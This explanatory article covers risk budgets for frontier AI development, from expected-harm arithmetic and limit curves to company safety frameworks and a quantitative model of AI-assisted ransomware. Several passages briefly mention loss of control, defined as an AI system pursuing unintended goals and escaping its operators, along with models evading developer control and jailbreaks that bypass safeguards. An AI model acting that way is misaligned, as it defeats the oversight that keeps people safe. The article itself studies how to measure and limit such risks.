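# Risk budgets for AI development and deployment

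## What a risk budget is

A risk budget is a numerical limit on the total harm an organisation may expose other people to. The organisation divides the limit among the activities that create the risk, and each activity may use only its share. Researchers have proposed such budgets for the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that these companies accept some risk on the public's behalf every time they train or release a model.

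Suppose a developer is allowed to add at most $20 million of expected harm to the world each year. It plans to release a coding agent, which criminals could use for hacking, and a research assistant for biologists, which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The developer estimates that the coding agent would add $14 million of expected harm a year and the biology assistant $9 million. Together they would exceed the limit by $3 million, so the developer must either hold one back or find safety measures that reduce the expected harm by at least that much.

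### The terms and the arithmetic

Safety standards in other industries define risk by severity and likelihood, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how far AI practice has drifted from those standards. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. Likelihood is the harm's probability or its frequency per year.

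Expected harm combines the two. For each possible outcome, multiply severity by probability, then add up the results. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for software that would track a deployed system's risk continuously, write this as

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) the harm it would cause and p(ω) its probability. Suppose the coding agent brings a 20% chance per year of $20 million in petty fraud, a 1% chance of a $500 million attack on a hospital chain, and a 0.01% chance of a $50 billion failure of the power grid. Then

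(0.20 × $20 million) + (0.01 × $500 million) + (0.0001 × $50 billion) = $4 million + $5 million + $5 million = $14 million a year.

The hospital attack and the grid failure contribute equally to the sum, although the grid failure would be a hundred times as destructive. Many people would give the grid failure more weight than that. Risk managers use the term tail risk for the part of a risk that comes from rare and very severe outcomes, and a single figure for expected harm does not show how much of the harm is tail risk.

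The figure also depends on much besides the model. Banerjee and Raju stress that the same system can carry different risks in different settings. A coding agent sold only to vetted security firms poses less risk than the same agent sold to anyone with a credit card. And because the budget limits the risk the developer *adds*, the $14 million means little until the developer names a baseline, the state of affairs without the system. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines that AI developers use, among them human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

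A mitigation is a safety measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Insurance does not count, since it moves the loss to someone else without reducing the harm. Residual risk is what remains after mitigations. If the developer adds a filter that halves the likelihood of the hospital attack and of the grid failure but does nothing about petty fraud, the coding agent's expected harm falls from $14 million to a residual $9 million. Adding the biology assistant's $9 million brings the total to $18 million, so both products fit within the budget. The size of the budget, here $20 million, is set by the risk tolerance, which is the total level of risk that a society, regulator or company has decided to accept.

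### Budgets, thresholds and safety spending

A threshold limits the risk from a single system or decision. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and describe companies in other industries comparing their estimates with it before each major decision. If a regulator had given the invented developer a threshold of $15 million per model instead of a yearly budget, the coding agent at $14 million and the biology assistant at $9 million would both pass without any filter. A third model at $12 million would also pass, as would any number of later models below the threshold, so the total risk could keep growing even though every release complied. A yearly budget limits that total because each release uses up part of it.

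In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Koessler and colleagues give "risk limits" and "risk tolerances" as other names for risk thresholds, and a threshold on the combined harm from all of a company's systems would limit the total, as a budget does. But it wouldn't divide that total into shares, so if the company exceeded it, nobody would know which team had to cut back.

Banerjee and Raju set separate limits on the risk from a system's datasets, hardware and models, and the three limits add up to the total budget B. Their formal test requires only that the combined risk not exceed B. A system can therefore pass when its datasets exceed their limit, if its hardware is far enough below its own. A stricter rule that made each limit binding would forbid this. They present the three-way split as a working approximation and do not claim that risk separates cleanly by cause.

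A risk budget is also easy to confuse with a safety budget, the money a company sets aside for testing, security and staff, especially when both are in dollars. If the filter on the coding agent costs $1 million a year to run, that $1 million is safety spending, while the $5 million of expected harm it removes is an entry in the risk budget. A company could double its safety spending without removing any risk if it bought the wrong things. The research literature uses "budget" in both senses. Banerjee and Raju, whose own budget limits harm, also review a method for combining several monitoring programs within a cost budget.

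### Where the idea enters AI governance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities or by estimates of risk, and companies have mostly chosen capabilities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that each developer instead start by stating how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time, and derive its technical limits from that.

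In their worked illustration, a developer that has quantified its risk tolerance can treat it as a "budget" and "spend" it on developing different capabilities, each with its own scenarios of harm. A developer that wants to improve its model's coding would set aside a larger portion for cyber misuse. Experts should guide the allocation, considering each capability's expected benefits and the model's intended use.

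Campos and colleagues pair two measurements to turn a share of the budget into something engineers can act on. A key risk indicator measures a sign of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and a key control indicator measures how well safety measures work. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. By the arithmetic above, that is a share of about $5 million. They concede that nobody can yet establish such links with confidence, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk under the tolerance.

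Four months later the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a memo from a meeting of experts in government, industry, academia and civil society. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) wrote mainly about tiers, which are bands of risk with responses fixed in advance for any system that falls in them. But they also argued that measures of severity and likelihood let risk managers create budgets that "balance safety and cost across development and deployment". Under such a budget, a company picks its own mitigations, each with a price and an estimated reduction in risk, as long as the result is socially acceptable. They also consider having a regulator mandate particular safeguards whatever they cost. They think this might work better while the science of mitigation is young, or where regulators do not trust companies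 to weigh safety against cost.

Caputo and colleagues are more doubtful than the earlier paper about how much can be quantified. They single out cybersecurity as a promising field because it has a record of past incidents as a baseline, reporting systems that will catch many new ones, and a good chance that small AI-enabled harms will appear before large ones. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it, looks much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely that its severity is hard to estimate. Damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment seems to them inherently qualitative.

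That doubt matters more for a budget than for a list of separate limits, because a total is only as complete as the harms that go into it. A company could stay within its allowance for cyberattacks while a risk that nobody had quantified was growing. The worry extends beyond Oxford. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than a hundred conference participants from eleven countries, listed quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open area of research and added that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

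### Why anyone wants a number

The case for a budget rests largely on what companies do now. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA, that have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safety measures without an estimate of the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that matches capabilities to safeguards, with one row for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company's planned protections for these models include filters, access controls for trusted users and security against theft of the model.

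Such a table shows which safeguards each ability requires, but not how much danger they remove. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold for hacking skill and its developer installs the required filter. Cutting the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 1% to 0.5% would remove $2.5 million of expected harm a year, while cutting it to 0.01% would remove $4.95 million. The developer would meet its commitment in both cases. Ziosi and colleagues argue that when capability stands in for risk, mitigations become harder to justify and calibrate, because nothing ties them to a concrete scenario of harm.

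Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. None expressed a risk tolerance as severity times probability, though some specified severity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). No company justified in advance why its planned safeguards would keep residual risk below its tolerance.

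SaferAI staff assigned these scores using criteria adapted from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so the low marks partly reflect differences from the scorers' own proposal. It is easier to verify that the numbers are missing, since anyone can check the published documents.

Companies have since moved partway toward risk budgets. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, requires regular reports that assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, refers to expected harm, but its headings state the conclusions in words rather than numbers, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied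 to risk.

Another argument is that companies already have a number for the risk they accept but don't state it, perhaps not even to themselves. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a conversation its staff often encountered. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak and points to a threat that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable because inaction seems at least as risky. The second person has then accepted at least 50,000 expected deaths (5% of a million). Further testing of the model would not settle their dispute, because they disagree about how much risk to accept.

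The argument is sound, but it shows only that choosing safeguards implies a tolerance for risk, not that anyone can estimate the 5% well enough to base a budget on it. Because of that problem, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and keep relying on capability thresholds for their decisions.

### The method in five steps

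1. **Set the total.** A regulator or, failing that, the company decides how much risk to accept over a stated period, much as nuclear regulators cap the yearly risk of death from a power plant. Fixing the figure first makes it harder to talk oneself into a higher one once a profitable model is waiting for release.
2. **Estimate.** Analysts build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, and attach a number to each step.
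3. **Divide.** The total goes out in shares to hazards, stages of development, systems or companies, as aviation divides a target for accidents among possible causes.
4. **Mitigate.** Where an estimate exceeds its share, the developer adds safety measures and estimates the residual risk again. If the available controls are not enough, Campos and colleagues would have it put development on hold until they are.
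5. **Check.** The developer and outside auditors test whether the safeguards work as assumed, and they keep testing after release. A new jailbreak or a more skilled group of attackers can raise the risk from a model that has not itself changed, and the estimate then has to be redone.

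## Setting the total: how much risk is acceptable

Somebody has to choose the size of the budget, which was $20 million a year in the invented example. They first have to choose the form of the limit, because two limits that look equally strict can permit very different dangers.

### The forms a limit can take

The simplest limit on total risk is a cap on expected harm per year. It suits a budget because expected harms can be added across products. But suppose one AI product causes $100 million of fraud every year, while another has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss and otherwise does no damage. Both have an expected harm of $100 million a year, so a developer could replace one with the other and stay within the cap. Banks and insurers can plan for the fraud, but the $100 billion loss could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims without compensation.

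A limit on tail risk distinguishes the two products. If a regulator allowed at most a 0.01% chance per year of a loss above $10 billion, the fraud-prone product would pass and the other would be at ten times the limit.

There is a reasonable case against treating large accidents as special. A death is as bad for the person who dies whether it happens alone or alongside a thousand others, and a regulator who spends extra to prevent large accidents may save fewer lives overall. The usual reply is that a large enough accident also destroys the hospitals, savings and institutions that people would need to recover from it. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger safety margins for harms that are more consequential and irreversible.

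A risk limit can also take the form "no more than X% chance of Y harm". Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, a 10% ceiling on the yearly chance that a large language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They offer combining a numerical probability with a verbal description of harm as a stopgap until analysts can quantify severity too. Such a limit is vague, since "damage" could mean damage to one substation or to a national grid.

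A risk limit that sets one probability and one loss threshold still doesn't cap how far losses can exceed that threshold. For example, if the limit is a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million or more, a product with a 0.9% yearly chance of a $50 billion loss would comply, although its expected harm is $450 million a year.

A limit curve gives a permitted frequency for every level of severity. Safety engineers plot the number of deaths along one axis and the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly along the other, and any activity above the line fails. The slope shows how much extra weight the regulator puts on large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which permits a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted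 probability falls a hundredfold, whereas a regulator who cared only about expected deaths would let it fall tenfold.

Some regulators use steps instead of a smooth line. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, has targets for the radiation dose that a fault could give any one person outside the site. For faults expected more than once in 1,000 years, the upper level is 1 millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. It rises to 10 millisieverts for faults expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and to 100 for rarer ones. The permitted dose rises roughly in proportion to the fault's rarity, so the targets give severe faults little of the extra weight that the Dutch curve gives them.

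The coarsest form is a grid that sorts risks into tiers by bands of likelihood and severity. Caputo and colleagues suggest four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In their example, a regulator might accept an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm but reject a 95% chance, and accept a 1% chance of a serious harm but reject a 5% chance.

Those percentages mean little without dollar amounts for the two harms, which the memo requires. Suppose "insignificant" means $1 million and "serious" means $1 billion. The regulator would then reject a 95% chance of the small loss, an expected harm of $950,000, but accept a 1% chance of the large one, an expected harm of $10 million. Most people want the reverse from a limit on catastrophes, and the problem is easy to miss in a grid labelled only with words.

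A limit of any form also needs a scope, which affects how strict a given number is. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month window would fit companies' planning cycles but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Geographic scope is harder to restrict for AI than for a power station, since AI companies sell worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected computer. Koessler and colleagues also suggest counting only direct effects, which would include harm by criminals who use a model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

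### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries, including these:

| Field | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
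| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year; acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

The UK nuclear limits are the most instructive for AI because there are two of them. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and regulators broadly accept a risk below 1 in a million. Between the two, an operator may run the plant only if it has cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a test that compares the cost of further safety measures with what they would achieve. An operator that estimates its risk at 1 in 20,000 has therefore met the upper limit but must still make any further reductions that are reasonably practicable. A budget with one fixed total gives a company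 no such reason to reduce risk further once it is within budget.

The two levels limit the risk to each person. The draft 2026 edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* includes the principle that "no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm". A cap on total harm doesn't guarantee this, because a company could stay under the cap while concentrating the risk on a few people, such as the patients of one hospital chain.

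For AI, a limit on each person's risk would be far too weak by itself. A power station endangers mainly the people who live near it, whereas a widely used AI model could affect almost everyone. A risk of 1 in a million per person per year, spread over 8 billion people, comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. Each person would face the same risk if an AI system had a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everybody. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between these cases, so an AI regulator would also need a limit on large accidents.

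The table also shows little agreement among authorities. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the Swiss and British authorities' levels differ by a factor of 100,000. Limits on the risk to one person vary less. Many regulators use 1 in a million per year, apparently because they copied one another.

### Figures for AI, in proposals and in law

AI laws have so far defined what counts as a catastrophe without setting an acceptable probability for one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New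 York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

Neither law sets a permitted probability, though "foreseeable and material" excludes fanciful scenarios. For a company with a risk budget of $20 million a year, a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident would use up the whole budget, while a 0.002% chance would use a thousandth of it. Both chances might count as material, and the statutes provide no way to determine which is tolerable.

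California largely lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage these risks, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives developers a reason to stay vague, because the state could hold them to any probability they published.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for accepting each systemic risk (the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They would normally define tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The criteria must also include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to cover capabilities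 that improve after testing, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. They find that companies' frameworks often leave the margin out.

The Code also accepts risk estimates in several formats. One of its examples is a table that pairs a probability of "X-Y%" with damage of "X-Y EUR", with the figures left for the company to fill in. The Code therefore requires a company to decide how much risk is acceptable and to record that decision, but no public body has set an amount.

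Research proposals come closer to a usable limit. Campos and colleagues use the 10% yearly chance of damaged infrastructure and the 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage described earlier. Both figures are illustrations, and nobody derived them from what the public would accept. The infrastructure figure would mean, on average, one such event every ten years from a single source.

### Deriving the number

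One way to set the total is to look at the risks people already tolerate. Koessler and colleagues found that some regulators had studied the danger people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Others looked at industries with similar benefits. American nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal.

The method is quick and the public can follow it, but the answer depends heavily on which risk is used for comparison. Drivers choose to drive and get most of the benefit themselves, while someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. People may also have tolerated past risks because they didn't know about them or had no alternative. Limits for the same death toll differ by a factor of 100,000, so a company that picked its own comparison could justify almost any figure.

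The other way is to weigh benefits against harm. Shipping regulators have tried this by estimating aviation's revenue per expected death, as a measure of its benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. If an AI regulator allowed one expected death per $1 billion of revenue, a company with revenue of $50 billion would get a budget of 50 expected deaths a year, and the budget would grow as the company sold more. A free model would get no allowance, even if it helped researchers cure a disease. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that company revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

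The economist Charles Jones took the weighing to its extreme in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simplest version, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years society stops, keeps the gains and faces no further risk. It picks T to maximise

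e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The left-hand part is the probability of surviving. The right-hand part is the wellbeing, u, that people get from consumption that started at c₀ and has grown for T years. Running the AI for longer raises consumption and lowers the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it. The best stopping point comes when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase.

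Suppose the AI delivers 10% growth a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, so that the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), it takes 40 years, during which consumption grows about 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches about 33%. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1, another standard assumption, the benefit shrinks faster and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of about 4%.

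So the acceptable total drops from one in three to about one in twenty-three, even though nothing about the AI has changed. The estimate of danger matters just as much. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, and society should never switch the AI on under either assumption.

Medical progress raises the acceptable risk. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, and they are measured in the same unit as the loss from extinction. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan, and valued distant years as much as near ones, would break even at a 50% chance of immediate extinction. Jones's fuller model discounts the future and gives lower figures, but the acceptable risk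 is still much higher when AI extends life than when it only makes people richer. Anyone who gives weight to people not yet born would accept far less risk, since extinction would also prevent all of those lives.

These models can help identify which disagreements matter in setting a risk budget, but they can't supply the figure. The disagreements are about how much people who are already well off gain from more wealth, whether AI will lengthen lives, and how much future generations count. Two people who disagree about these questions could share every estimate of AI's dangers, and one could still accept a total risk many times larger than the other would.

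For ordinary harms, Caputo and colleagues think benefits should eventually count but find them even harder to measure than risks. It is hard to estimate how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, and harder still to compare a rise in national income with deaths from a terrorist attack. They suggest that risk managers focus on harm until the measurements improve.

### What companies have committed to

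In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks. Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

Companies did better at describing the outcomes they fear than at setting an acceptable probability for them. Meta scored 75% on the narrower question of whether it describes its intolerable outcomes in words, because its framework lists one for each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave figures for deaths and damage from misuse but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) because it considered those thresholds still exploratory.

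Companies scored lowest on process, with almost every company getting zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance, and for justifying departures from the norms of other industries. Companies can't fairly be blamed for lacking a precise estimate of the risk of loss of control, because nobody has one. But they could publish a draft limit and ask for comments without any new science. American nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals in the 1980s.

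Some of these scores are out of date. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed, and it revised the new policy in July. Its new reports on overall risk are closer to what a budget needs than a list of capabilities is. But neither a reader nor a regulator trying to add up the risk from several companies could tell whether "low" meant a 0.1% or a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe.

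### Who should decide

Researchers who have proposed numerical limits mostly want governments to set them. Campos and colleagues want regulators to do this through democratic processes, and cite aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that companies know the technology best, but argue that they shouldn't decide how much danger everyone else faces, especially when they could lose customers by setting a strict limit. They suggest finding out what the public would accept by surveying affected people or inferring their preferences from the risks they already take.

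Experts in a broader survey generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together and that neither AI companies nor governments should do it alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 specialists in late 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. Respondents also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them, but they did not agree on how to justify a particular number.

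The survey is useful evidence of what specialists think, but weak evidence of public opinion, because most of the people invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

Even where a government regulator has set the limits for decades, the question of who should set them can reopen. Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The executive did so in its guidelines on nuclear risk, HSE (1988). Almost forty years later, the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concluded that the government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard.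 The energy minister, Shanks (2026), accepted the review's finding that the system had become "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". According to the law firm Reed Smith, in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, ministers also planned to appoint an expert panel to report by June 2026 on how the industry applies the HSE guidelines.

The dispute is about who is responsible for the trade-off between safety and cheap, reliable power. Engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor will fail, but they cannot calculate how high a chance the neighbours should accept. For AI, this becomes an objection to risk budgets as a whole, because accepting risk on other people's behalf is a political choice, and expressing it as a number can make it look technical. A published limit might also make deaths within it seem approved in advance. And any one government that set a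 limit would be choosing for people abroad who cannot vote in its elections.

Leaving the limit unstated doesn't avoid the choice, because a company's safeguards already imply how much risk it tolerates. Campos and colleagues point out that outsiders mostly can't tell what that level is. If the company stated it, a legislator could argue that it is too high, or a patient waiting for a new drug could argue that it is too low.

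That reply answers the complaint about false precision better than the complaint about legitimacy. A company that publishes its own limit lets others see the decision, but it is still deciding for everyone else. Company limits are therefore best treated as provisional, open to challenge until a public body adopts or replaces them. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, and that companies should do so in the meantime. They expect agreement to be hard to reach, and see that as a reason to start the discussion early.

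## Estimating the risk of an AI system

A company can't tell whether it is within any kind of risk limit until somebody has estimated the risk. A new AI model has no accident record, so analysts have to build the estimate from smaller quantities they know something about. In December 2025, staff at SaferAI published a six-step method for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They tried it on cyberattacks in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

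### The risk equation

The method multiplies three things: how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse it splits the first of these in two, which gives

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The split is useful because AI can raise the number of attacks both by drawing in people who previously lacked the skill and by letting existing criminals work faster.

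An attack usually has several steps and fails if any of them fails. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where s₁ is success at the first step, and the vertical bar means "given that". The conditions matter because the attackers who reach the second step are not a random sample. They have already broken in somewhere, so they are probably more skilled, or have picked a weaker victim, than those who failed.

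Here is an invented example. Suppose there are 100 ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Each gang attempts 20 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million:

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million a year.

The 5% is the product of the success rates at three steps. Half of all attempts get into the victim's network, 40% of those reach the important machines, and 25% of those lock the files before anyone stops the attack (0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05).

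Now suppose the gangs get hold of a capable AI model. Another 25 gangs form because newcomers need less skill, and each gang has time for 32 attempts. The model raises the chance of getting in from 50% to 68% and the chance of reaching the important machines from 40% to 50%, but doesn't help with the last step. The success rate is now 8.5%, and

125 × 32 × 0.085 × $1 million = $340 million a year.

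The marginal risk is the difference, $240 million a year. If each factor changed alone, the extra gangs would add $25 million, the extra attempts $60 million and the higher success rate $70 million, or $155 million altogether. The other $85 million arises because the factors multiply, since the new gangs also make more attempts and more of those attempts succeed. An analyst who estimated each effect separately and added them up would miss more than a third of the marginal risk.

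The $240 million is the difference in harm between a world with AI and a world without it, so it can't be attributed to a single company. Suppose the gangs could already cause $340 million of harm with other companies' models, and one developer's new release raised that to $355 million. The release would add $15 million, or three-quarters of the $20 million yearly budget in the earlier example.

### Scenarios, parameters and a baseline

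Murray and colleagues first choose which scenarios to model by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They sort attackers with a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that runs from amateur hobbyists to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. There are 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. They favour scenarios that have a historical record or in which they expect AI to help most.

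The cyber study ended up with nine scenarios:

- amateurs who use phishing emails to redirect a company's payments
- small groups that buy stolen passwords and threaten to publish a victim's data
- small groups that steal passwords and sell them to other criminals
- gangs that flood a company's website with traffic to knock it offline
- ransomware attacks on small companies, and on large ones
- sabotage of a regional electricity utility, and of a large one
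- state espionage against a weapons manufacturer.

Favouring attacks with a track record makes the numbers easier to find, but it leaves out attacks that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues think this may be justified over the next twelve months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total. That is reasonable for everyday cybercrime but less convincing for catastrophes, since many of the worst ones have never happened. The cyber study gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline number of such attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so analysts would have to invent an absolute number.

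The second step breaks each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate. The cyber study takes the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue which lists 14 tactics such as gaining access, moving between machines and stealing data. The analysts include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match to a test of an AI model, and the answers show which step holds attackers back. But an expert who is asked only whether a state's hackers will get into a network can take every possible route into account, while a detailed model includes only the routes its builders thought of. If one route works 30% of the time and a second, independent route works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time (0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.20). A model that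 left out the second route would give 30%.

In the third step, analysts estimate the baseline risk, meaning the harm each scenario would cause if attackers got no real benefit from AI. Murray and colleagues published their full working for ransomware attacks on small companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees:

| Parameter | Most likely value | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this type | 10 | 1 to 40 |
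| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

An attempt must get through nine uncertain steps to succeed. Each step has at least a 50% chance of working, but only 6.4% of attempts get through all nine. Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million a year.

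Some of these inputs are well documented, such as the recovery cost, which comes from a survey of companies that had suffered attacks. Others, such as the figure of ten gangs, rest on a series of guesses. The analysts began with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who rent ransomware from its makers and carry out the attacks, by assuming that the three biggest ransomware operations had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each. They then assumed that 200 of the 700 were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the remainder broke in through flaws in internet-facing software. The number of attempts is a compromise between three estimates, 150 (what a gang of ten could manage), 350 (implied by records of successful attacks) and 400 (what a gang would need for a steady income).

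An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test involved only one reviewer and planted mistakes. An honest mistake that most of the field shares would be harder to spot.

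A baseline also makes less sense for loss of control. Ransomware existed before capable AI, so it has an earlier rate to start from, but loss of control has none because it involves an AI system escaping its operators. Experts therefore have to estimate every parameter from scratch.

### From test scores to changes in risk

The method's fourth step ties each parameter to a key risk indicator, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks that any model can attempt. Once experts have judged what a given score implies about the danger, analysts can look up a new model's risk from its score. This is faster than convening experts for every new model.

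Murray and colleagues considered red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. Both can reveal more than a benchmark, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce for most purposes. Murray and colleagues think a usable benchmark must be relevant to the scenario, accepted by researchers and "unsaturated", meaning the best models still score well below the maximum.

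The cyber study reviewed two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench takes its hacking puzzles from competitions and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team needed to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The study rejected most of the others because they relied on multiple-choice questions or used another AI model to grade answers.

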